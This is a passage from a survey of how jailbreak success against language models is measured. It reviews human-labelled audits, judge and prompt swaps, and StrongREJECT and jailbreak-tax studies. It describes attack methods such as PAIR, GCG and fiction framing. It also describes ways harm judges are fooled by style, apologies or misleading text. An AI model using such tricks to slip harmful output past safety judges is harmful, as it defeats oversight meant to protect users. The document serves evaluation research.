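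Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision. This lowers the classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, but it also lowers Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from the true rate.

These results don't show that model judges in general miss most harm. Gao used small models, compressed them to 4-bit numbers to fit on a free graphics card, and did not tune the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B had an F1 score of 0.29 in Gao's test, but averaged at least 0.85 across five prompts in Biskupski and Kleber's first round of tests. About half the items in both studies were labeled harmful, so the share of harmful responses can't explain the gap. The more likely causes are the prompt, the compression and the data, since Gao's completions came largely from attacks.

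### The "coin flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, presents the strongest evidence against automated scorers. It argues that researchers validate scorers on one set of responses, then use them on responses from other attacks and targets, and on harms that are harder to recognise, such as subtle propaganda. The paper concludes that model judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" under these conditions.

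The researchers randomly chose 100 of HarmBench's 400 text-only goals and tested four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B) with five attack methods. One method repeatedly sent the plain request. PAIR had another model rewrite the request, and Best-of-N sent up to 10,000 random variations of it. GCG searched for text to add to the prompt, and a variant, GCG-REINFORCE, also used a judge's scores to guide that search.

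They then ran StrongREJECT's trained classifier on all the responses, and people labelled only those it scored above 0.5. Most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text, and labelling them would have used up the budget while revealing few disagreements.

The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response counted as harmful if it was labelled 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or higher. Annotators judged whether the target had tried to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators through the company Labelbox for another 4,272. These annotators first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

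These two batches total 6,642 labels, which matches ICML's listing of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, although the March 2026 preprint gives 6,442 in one place. The preprint also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are almost certainly swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the preprint notes that the labels become rarer from 1 to 5. If the counts are right, people disagreed with StrongREJECT's classifier on nearly four-fifths of the responses it had flagged.

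The researchers compared four other scorers (HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge) on a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of target and attack. Many accuracies were close to 50%. On responses to plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B.

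Changing the scorers' cut-offs would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a cut-off, is the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so scoring at random would give 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. People also did not rate responses from later stages of an attack as consistently more harmful than those from earlier stages, so some of the attacks' apparent progress may have been noise in the judge's scores.

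### Agreement among scorers

If single scorers are unreliable, a panel of them might do better. To test this, *A Coin Flip for Safety* defines a concordance score for each response:

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of scorers that call the response harmful. With four scorers, $S$ is 1 if all agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. For several goals, the average was close to 1 while the scorers consistently contradicted the human labels. Averaging the scorers' outputs did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. This fits the earlier finding that HarmBench's two classifiers share many of their errors, and it means that a unanimous panel is weak evidence of a correct verdict.

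The researchers released two datasets based on these results. ReliableBench keeps the 41 goals on which the scorers were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53% for all the goals (the preprint gives both figures). Some of that improvement arises because the researchers chose the goals using the same accuracy measurements they then reported. A benchmark of goals that are easy to score may also leave out subtler harms, so a model with a low attack success rate on it could still produce them.

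JudgeStressTest collects 971 responses on which at most one of the four scorers matched the human label. To check that these responses are hard for scorers in general, the researchers held out each scorer in turn and picked responses using only the other three. When one of those three had matched the human label, the held-out scorer matched it only 34% to 45% of the time, and less often when none had.

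Some of these cases may be labeling mistakes. The review of 90 assignments suggests that about 5% of the labels in the balanced subset are wrong, which would be about 137 labels. Many of these would end up in a dataset made up of responses on which nearly every scorer disagrees with the label.

### What 50% accuracy means here

StrongREJECT's classifier had flagged every response in the audit's balanced subset, and exactly half of them were harmful. Its own accuracy there would therefore be 50% by construction, even if it had judged 99% of all the responses correctly. Any scorer that usually agrees with StrongREJECT would also have an accuracy near 50% on this subset. The four scorers' near-chance result therefore doesn't measure their accuracy over all responses.

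Suppose a campaign produces 10,000 responses, 110 of them harmful. A screening scorer flags 500, including all 110. A second scorer correctly labels the other 9,500 as harmless, but it mislabels half of the 500 flagged responses, including half of the harmful ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%. Yet it labels 250 responses as harmful, of which 55 are, so the measured success rate is 2.5% when the true rate is 1.1%.

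The audit also cannot measure recall, because nobody checked for harmful responses among those that StrongREJECT had not flagged. The paper corrects its success rates by multiplying them by precision, so the true rates could be higher than the corrected ones if StrongREJECT missed many harmful responses.

The poor ranking scores are harder to discount, since a scorer that flags everything could still give harmful responses higher scores. Selection may also partly explain them, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which any scorer would rank correctly, and left the responses that are hard to tell apart.

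The audit shows that a second scorer may add little once a first one has flagged a response. If one scorer had steered these attacks and another had given the final verdict, the second verdict would have been little better than a guess. A single flag was also weak evidence that an attack had succeeded. If 22% of flags are correct, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. If the errors are also independent, ten flagged responses to the same goal have a 92% chance of including at least one real success.

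### Why results for the same scorer differ

Five of the comparisons tested HarmBench's classifier, with the following results. The figures for Wan and colleagues were calculated from the classifier's 27 errors on the 1,040 responses they labelled by hand, and the harmful share for JailbreakQR was calculated from JADES's published scores.

| Comparison | Responses | Share harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
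| HarmBench's own validation | 600 completions, half of them flagged by the classifier | About half | 93.2% |
| Gao | 596 from HarmBench's validation data | 45% | 90.1% |
| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | 400 from JailbreakQR | 53% | 88.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,040 responses to GCG | 5% | 97.4% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Responses to plain requests that StrongREJECT had flagged, two targets | 50%, by design | 45% and 58% |

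The result with the highest accuracy in the table, 97.4%, also has the worst recall. Wan and colleagues found only 48 harmful responses, and the classifier missed 21 of them. Accuracy was still high because nearly all the responses were harmless and the classifier wrongly flagged only 6 of those. Kappa works out to about 0.65. Across the eight scorers in that study, kappa ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.81 for a GPT-4o judge whose prompt stated criteria for harm.

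The choice of responses can change a scorer's measured accuracy, even within one study. All eight scorers rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses, accepted 10, and disagreed on the other 112. HarmBench's classifier is 97% accurate on the full set but somewhere between 77% and 82% accurate on those 112. A study that samples all of a target's responses will therefore mostly measure how well scorers recognise refusals, and the same scorers will look much less accurate if the study samples disputed responses instead.

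Annotators also apply different criteria. The only annotator in Wan and colleagues' study counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted hacking instructions as harmful even if they would not work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response to any request counted as harmful if it attempted to comply. The usage policies that Mondal and colleagues gave their annotators differ from both. A scorer can therefore apply its own definition correctly and still disagree with the labels. For example, OpenAI's moderation service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and those flags would be errors under any sensible definition.

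There is less evidence about how language affects agreement. Biskupski and Kleber, Wan and colleagues, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* all used only English. Mondal and colleagues found the highest agreement in Punjabi, although the models they tested were probably trained on less Punjabi than Hindi. But they had only 100 responses per language, and the share of successful attacks ranged from 49% in Hindi to 80% in Bengali, so the effect of language is hard to separate from the effect of the mix of responses.

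The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 27B in the audit suggests that scorers' accuracy also depends on the target model. On average, the audit's four scorers were slightly less accurate on responses from the smaller models. Most of the labelled responses in these studies come from small open models, or from hosted models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini that have since been replaced by newer ones.

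## Controlled experiments: changing only the scorer or the wording

The human-labelled comparisons used different targets, attacks and annotators, so it is hard to tell why a scorer did well in one study and badly in another. A controlled experiment changes one thing at a time. Researchers can run two scorers over the same stored responses, or give one scorer the same content in two styles. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from the scorer, apart from random variation, which researchers can measure by repeating the runs.

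These experiments measure how much a success rate depends on the choice of scorer, or on features of a response that should not matter. They don't need human labels for that. But if two scorers apply the same success criterion and disagree about a response, one of them is wrong, and the experiment can't establish which without a trusted reference.

### Swapping the scorers in garak

Erez and colleagues ran version 0.13.2 of garak against three targets: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each target three times at temperature 0, with up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories, and collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They scored each pair with garak's default scorers, most of which are rule-based, and then had xAI's Grok-4.1 score the same pairs with one general rubric for attack success.

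For each category, they calculated the disagreement rate

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i, y_i) \neq E_2(x_i, y_i)\}$$

where $y_i$ is the target's response to prompt $x_i$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two scorers, and the term inside the sum is 1 if their verdicts differ and 0 if they match. $D$ was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in a category called Continuation to 97% in one called Misleading.

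$D$ can be high even when the two scorers give similar attack success rates. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, 20 are flagged only by the first scorer and 15 only by the second. $D$ is 35%, but the success rates differ by 5 percentage points. Swapping scorers can change the success rate by at most $D$, and by that much only if all the disagreements go the same way.

Random errors cannot explain a $D$ of 97%, because two scorers that each flipped a coin would disagree only about half the time. Scorers that disagree this often are giving nearly opposite results, which points to a faulty rule or different definitions of success.

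### A model as the reference

To estimate which scorer was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the responses in the 22 categories with high disagreement. They gave it the goal of the attack, the prompt and the response, but not the earlier verdicts. If GPT-5.2's verdicts are treated as correct, the default scorers averaged 72% accuracy across these categories and Grok averaged 89%. The table shows these averages and the results for some of the categories. Its last column gives the majority verdict of Grok and two other model judges.

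| Category | Default scorer (%) | Grok-4.1 (%) | Majority of three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| MalwareGen | 20.7 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Divergence | 37.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Topic | 51.2 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| ANSI Escape | 89.3 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| AV Spam Scanning | 100.0 | 97.8 | 93.3 |
| Leak Replay | 88.0 | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| TAP | 82.1 | 74.6 | 94.0 |
| All 22 categories | 72.4 | 89.3 | 88.1 |

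The first three categories account for over 60% of Grok's advantage. In the other 19, the default scorers average 81% and Grok averages 88%. The default scorer for Misleading matched the reference only 2% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would make it 98% accurate without a model judge.

The default scorers did better in the four categories from ANSI Escape to TAP, although the difference for ANSI Escape is negligible. Outputs in the first three of these are checked for particular text, such as terminal control codes or strings that antivirus software recognises. Pattern matching suits this kind of check, as it did for the invented ingredient in the café's soup recipe.

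GPT-5.2 is an imperfect reference. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of those labels (kappa 0.85). It wrongly flagged 10 responses and missed 4 successful attacks. If it is wrong 7% of the time overall, Grok's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and the default scorers' from 65% to 79%. Grok would therefore still be more accurate on average, even in the worst case. The results for single categories are much less certain, because 200 labels across 25 categories is only about eight per category.

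Some of the default scorers' apparent errors may also come from a different success criterion. Grok and GPT-5.2 both used general rubrics, and GPT-5.2's counted any response that advanced the attacker's goal as a success. Many of garak's default scorers check for something narrower, such as the absence of a refusal phrase. Two models with similar instructions can agree with each other and still apply a different standard than the category's designers intended. In the Topic category, neither the default scorer nor Grok reached 60% accuracy. Erez and colleagues suggest that low accuracy for both scorers may mean the definition of success is ambiguous, and that testers may need to refine or remove such attacks.

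The paper also puts an interval around each success rate by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. Some are as wide as ±33 percentage points. Like $D$, these intervals are outer limits, reached only if every disagreement goes the same way, so they shouldn't be read as ordinary confidence intervals.

### Voting and cost

The other two judges in the vote, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, were 85% and 82% accurate against the same reference. The majority verdict was 88% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone. It beat Grok in 8 categories, tied in 3 and lost in 11. In Leak Replay, the two weaker judges often outvoted Grok when it was right, but in TAP they corrected many of its mistakes.

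If the three judges had erred independently within each category, their majority verdict would have been about 93% accurate. Its actual accuracy was lower, which suggests that the judges often made the same mistakes, as the scorers in the human-labelled audit did.

A scan with garak's default scorers cost between $14 and $15, nearly all of it for the targets' responses. Having Grok score every category added $5.25. Nearly half of Grok's input came from one category, Latent Injection, which has very long prompts. Erez and colleagues therefore replaced the default scorers one at a time, starting with those where the switch would help most. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra $0.15, and further ones raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell slightly as Grok replaced default scorers that were more accurate.

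These figures are a little optimistic, because the researchers used the same GPT-5.2 verdicts to choose the replacements and to measure the improvement. A tester who copied the method would also have to pay for one full comparison to find out which scorers to replace, so the savings would come only in later scans.

### Swapping one model judge for another

Model judges can also disagree with each other. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to measure how extra training affected the safety of small models. As a check, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the same 3,150 responses from Llama 3 8B, in ten languages, as safe, unsafe or invalid. Invalid responses were incoherent or irrelevant and did not count as successful attacks.

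Claude labelled 478 responses unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 417, so the success rate differed by 1.9 percentage points. The judges differed more on invalid responses, where Claude counted 199 and GPT-4o counted 305. About half of that difference came from Swahili (71 for Claude, 94 for GPT-4o) and Javanese (111 and 139), the two languages in which the target most often produced invalid text. (The published Javanese counts contain an error, because they add up to 335 for each judge and there were only 315 prompts.) When a target writes a language badly, the success rate depends partly on how well the judge can interpret garbled answers.

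The 1.9-point effect of changing the judge is larger than the 1.4 points that the extra training added to Llama 3 8B's success rate in the main experiment. Using one judge throughout might not cancel this effect, because training also changed how often the model produced invalid text. The paper found that the 1.4-point rise was not statistically significant across repeated training runs. Gemma 2 2B's success rate rose by 16.6 points, far too much for the choice of judge to explain.

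The paper reports only each judge's total. These totals may understate how much the judges disagreed, and they don't show which judge was more accurate. In a separate sample of 300 responses from the retrained models, GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe and people labelled 136. If GPT-4o was also too strict on the Llama responses, Claude's higher count would be further from a human count than GPT-4o's.

In *ADVERSA*, a pilot study by Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an attacking model held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models then scored every response from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two of them gave the response a 4 or a 5.

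By this rule, four conversations ended in a successful attack, and in each case all three judges gave a 4 or a 5. The judges mostly disagreed over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2. For example, GPT-5.2 refused one request while acknowledging the topic, and the judges scored its response 1, 2 and 1. Such differences affect an average score but not a success rate with a cut-off of 4.

The pilot is too small to show that frontier models generally agree on serious cases. Each combination of target and goal had only one conversation, and there were no human labels. The judges also scored their own responses a third of the time, and Owiredu-Ashley had too little data to test whether they favoured themselves.

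### Rewording the judge's instructions

Changing the judge's prompt can matter as much as changing the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to HarmBench's 400 text-only behaviours and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score all of them with 12 prompts. The prompts shared one definition of harm but varied in whether the judge assessed each claim separately and whether it played the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

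DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Most of this variation came from the wording, since three prompts of the same type gave rates up to 20 percentage points apart. GPT-4.1's rate varied by 2.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt.

Most of the wording's effect came from copyright, where the average rate across models varied by 39.6 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the behaviours, so it can move the overall rate by 9.9 points. The wording had only a modest effect on the other categories, which together can move the overall rate by at most about 2.7 points. HarmBench's standard procedure would avoid most of this variation because it compares hashes for copyright.

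The study has no human labels, so it cannot establish whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Zhang therefore calls current benchmarks under-specified and suggests publishing the exact judge prompt and the range of results under several wordings.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a smaller check in which the judge's prompt was paraphrased. The new harm scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones. This seems more reassuring, but correlation doesn't detect a shift of the same amount in every score. If the new prompt added 0.2 to each score, the correlation would be 1, yet every response that had scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would cross a cut-off of 0.5 and count as a success.

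Judges can also respond too little to their instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One definition treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a multilingual dataset, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one.

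The judges seem to have relied on ideas of safety from their training. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of these tests were on users' requests, although the paper reports a similar pattern for responses.

This is a problem for frameworks such as PyRIT and Promptfoo, which let testers set the success criterion by writing a rubric. If the rubric differs from the judge's usual standard, the judge may apply its own standard to some responses. Testers can check for this by having the judge score examples that should get different results under the two standards.

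### The same content in another style

A scorer should give the same verdict to a harmful answer whether it comes as a list or as a story. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested this with 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewrites, made without access to the original labels, matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the responses were.

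The table shows how four classifiers did on the originals and the stories. The success rates follow from the published error rates, and the true success rate is 50% for both sets.

| Classifier | Harmful responses missed: original → story | False alarms: original → story | Measured success rate: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 30% → 17% |
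| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 54% → 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 55% → 47% |

HarmBench's classifier would make a target that answered in stories look 16 points safer than one that gave the same harmful content plainly, while Llama Guard 3 would make it look slightly more dangerous. Some jailbreaks involve asking for fiction, so the same error could distort comparisons between attacks. Lists made little difference to any of the classifiers. News reports mainly affected HarmBench's classifier, which missed 24% of the harmful news reports.

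With only 50 harmful responses, each one accounts for 2 percentage points, so the smaller changes in the table could be noise. The increase for HarmBench's classifier corresponds to 12 more missed responses. Text written to mislead a judge can have a much larger effect. In one test by Eiras and colleagues, it led a classifier to label every harmful response safe.

### Apologies, disclaimers and other additions

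In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) studied smaller changes, such as an apologetic opening, a reference to an authority or a closing offer of help. They had 11 general-purpose models decide which of two responses was safer, or whether they were equally safe.

In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy of itself that began with an apology, so the correct answer was always a tie. The researchers subtracted the share of cases in which the judge preferred the original from the share in which it preferred the apologetic copy. The difference was +97 points for GPT-4 Turbo and +83 for GPT-4o, but −49 for Command R, which preferred responses without the apology. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2.

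These figures exaggerate the practical effect, because when two responses are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide the verdict. The second test used 2,303 pairs of responses from different models, which usually differed in other ways too. Adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points, though order can't affect a scorer that reads one response at a time. Making responses longer without changing their meaning had little effect. These numbers can't be converted directly into errors in an attack success rate, because the judges were comparing responses rather than deciding whether each was harmful.

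The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of the pairs, and judges with higher agreement were not consistently less sensitive to the additions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe responses in a labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge that only recognises apologies will agree with people most of the time. That judge will then fail on a target that apologises and goes on to comply.

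They also tried panels of judges. The best combined three models, two of which had opposite preferences for response order. It was less sensitive than most single judges but still reacted to apologies and to order. The researchers picked its members using results from the same tests, so it might do less well on new data.

Newer judges seem less sensitive to tone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, gave eight scorers 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench, with and without extra text at the beginning or end. The replies were not reworded, so rewording could not have changed their meaning. The researchers also scored the unmodified replies several times with most of the judges to measure how often each judge's verdict changed by chance.

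Additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moralising remarks, overturned 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, several times the rate at which those judges' verdicts changed by chance. The other model judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, changed no more than 0.6% of their correct verdicts. DeepSeek's judge gave inconsistent verdicts across repeat runs on 4.8% of the unmodified replies, which was more than any addition changed. Without the repeat runs, these random changes could have been mistaken for an effect of tone.

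Additions that also made a new claim had about three times as much effect on GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4. The most damaging addition reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies, but only 1.7% when the model used a stricter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing. Zhou and colleagues did not rewrite whole replies, so their results don't show whether newer judges still miss harmful content in stories.

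Changes in tone never overturned a correct verdict by the baseline keyword rule. However, the rule agreed with GPT-4o-mini's stricter rubric on only 60% of the unmodified replies.

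## Would responses scored as harmful be of use?

A scorer can apply its criterion perfectly and still count a response as harmful when it would not help anyone do harm. Studies use three main criteria for a successful attack: the target did not refuse, it tried to comply, or its answer would help someone cause harm.

Suppose the café's chatbot tells an attacker, "Sure, here's the chef's recipe!" and gives a full but invented list of ingredients and steps. The attack succeeded by the first criterion, because the chatbot didn't refuse, and by the second, which is roughly HarmBench's, because the chatbot appears to have tried. It failed by the third, because a rival café still couldn't make the soup. "Sure, I love that soup!" would be a success by the first criterion only. A refusal can also be useful to the attacker, as in "I can't share the recipe, but the secret is smoked paprika."

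*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two judge prompts. Under one, a response is a success only if it contains explicit malicious content that meaningfully advances harmful behaviour. Under the other, a response is a refusal only if it clearly declines. A reply such as "Sure, I love that soup!" is neither, so the success and refusal rates need not add up to 100%. Scorers often lack a detailed standard for usefulness. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 37 jailbreak studies and found that their evaluation systems had no criteria specific to each request.

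### StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark around usefulness because they doubted the success rates in jailbreak papers, which were often close to 100%. One paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce that result, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

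They also criticized the requests. AdvBench, a popular list of 520 requests, includes 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. Another list includes "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without giving any symptoms.

StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibited at the time. Someone with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. This makes responses easier to check and less dangerous to publish, but it also means a full score doesn't show that the target offered anything beyond a web search.

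A model judge, GPT-4o-mini in the paper, supplies the ratings described earlier, which combine as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 or 0 and the other two ratings are on the converted scale. A response with 5 out of 5 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets $(1 + 0.25)/2$, or about 0.63. Neither rating directly measures accuracy. The café chatbot's invented recipe could get full marks from a judge that doesn't know the real one.

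To test the scorer, Souly and colleagues applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 of the requests and collected the responses. Few of the jailbreaks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, so the team added Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral without its safety training. Five hired raters scored each response, and the team treated the median as the correct score. The budget of $2,500 paid for 1,361 scored responses. The table shows how far each scorer's results were from the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

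| Scorer | Average bias | Average error | Average error where people scored above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, model judge | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

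The published averages imply that people gave about three-quarters of the responses the lowest possible score. StrongREJECT's scores were closer to the human scores than those of the GPT-4 and PAIR judges, mainly because it was better at identifying these responses as useless. On the rest, its scores were only slightly closer to the human scores than GPT-4 Judge's were.

Scoring by refusal phrases did worst. Its ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to be the reverse of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT's model judge.

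HarmBench's classifier agreed with the human raters almost as well as StrongREJECT did, even though it looks for attempts to comply. This is probably because responses that tried to comply usually also seemed useful to the raters. StrongREJECT did not agree this well with people on every dataset. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people later disagreed with its trained version on most of the responses it flagged as harmful.

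### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

Souly and colleagues suggest that other scorers overstate success because jailbreaks make a target more willing to answer but less able to answer well. They tested this in two experiments where the model would answer even without a jailbreak. In one, they applied 37 jailbreaks to the 313 requests and sent them to Dolphin, which answers harmful requests. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and had GPT-4o answer them. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

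The second experiment is more convincing because its questions have known answers, whereas in the first, StrongREJECT's own judge scored Dolphin's responses. But both experiments measured refusals by phrase matching, the least accurate scorer in the table. A jailbreak that makes a target incoherent will produce poor answers and few refusal phrases, so phrase matching may account for part of the correlation.

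Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss only on questions with checkable answers. They made models refuse harmless questions, then tried eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They made Llama 3.1 refuse maths or biology questions through an instruction or extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safeguards and reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs, keeping the numbers the same. They kept only problems that Claude could solve when the story involved unicorns or magic potions instead, so that odd wording alone would not explain a wrong answer.

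They define the jailbreak tax as

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and JailUtil is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. On a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% right. Under PAIR, the tax was 91% (the paper's abstract says up to 92%), so only about 8% of its answers were right.

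Some other attacks, including a simple added instruction to answer the questions, barely reduced the model's performance, so the model had kept its ability to do maths. PAIR's rewriting may sometimes change the question, so part of the drop in performance under PAIR may not come from the target model. The researchers also tested a version of PAIR with instructions to leave the question unchanged.

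Attack success and the jailbreak tax were not clearly correlated. For example, a hypothetical attack that gets Llama to answer half of 100 maths problems without reducing its accuracy would yield about 47 correct answers. An attack that gets it to answer all 100 with a 91% jailbreak tax would yield about 8, despite having twice the attack success rate. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of the reworded problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

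The tax was about as high for the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, as for the smaller ones. More recently, however, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found smaller losses in more capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and they appeared substantial in a preliminary test of agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps.

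StrongREJECT's finding that jailbreaks generally damage answers therefore partly reflects the models of 2024. The Claude study covers one company's models and mostly one subject, and it calls for others to repeat it elsewhere. Most of its jailbreaks also fail against the classifiers that currently protect deployed models, so it measures the quality of answers after a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed. Still, it concludes that developers shouldn't rely on degraded answers when they argue that a model is safe to release.

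### Answers that only sound harmful

Scorers often can't tell a correct harmful answer from a wrong one. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two groups of experts review 200 randomly sampled responses. The experts judged 90 (45%) to be genuinely malicious.

| Scorer | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench refusal phrases | 40 | 55 | 50 | 47.5% |
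| HarmBench | 70 | 40 | 20 | 55% |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 22 | 39.5% |

The phrase list misclassified more than half of the responses, but its estimate came closest to the true rate because its false alarms and misses were almost equal in number.

BabyBLUE is Mei and colleagues' own system. It starts with HarmBench's classifier and then checks the responses that the classifier flagged, for example by running code in an isolated environment or comparing factual claims with experts' reference answers. Judging from the totals, these further checks removed 31 flags, 29 of them false alarms. BabyBLUE had an advantage because half of the responses came from its own dataset, which the researchers had designed to suit its checks.

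For *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 harmful question-and-answer pairs based on real information, then replaced the facts with fabrications while keeping the malicious tone. Four models scored the results, each using five published judge prompts. Even with every fact replaced, the models flagged 76% of the answers on average. The figure was at least 98% for every model with JailbreakBench's prompt, but ranged from 0% to 60% with another. These flags are errors if an attack succeeds only when the answer is useful, but many would be correct if an attempt to comply is enough.

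Yan and colleagues also tested what the four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5) knew about drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, reordering the options each time. The models were right all three times on 48% to 58% of questions, and at least once on 82% to 84%. The researchers interpret the 82% to 84% as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge, but guessing at random among four options would give at least one right answer in three tries 58% of the time ($1 - 0.75^3$). On true-or-false questions, the models scored only 62% to 67%.

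The paper contrasts this patchy knowledge with attacks' near-total success rates on AdvBench. But it tested knowledge without jailbreaks and on different questions, so it can't show what share of successful attacks produce wrong answers.

### Deliberately poor answers

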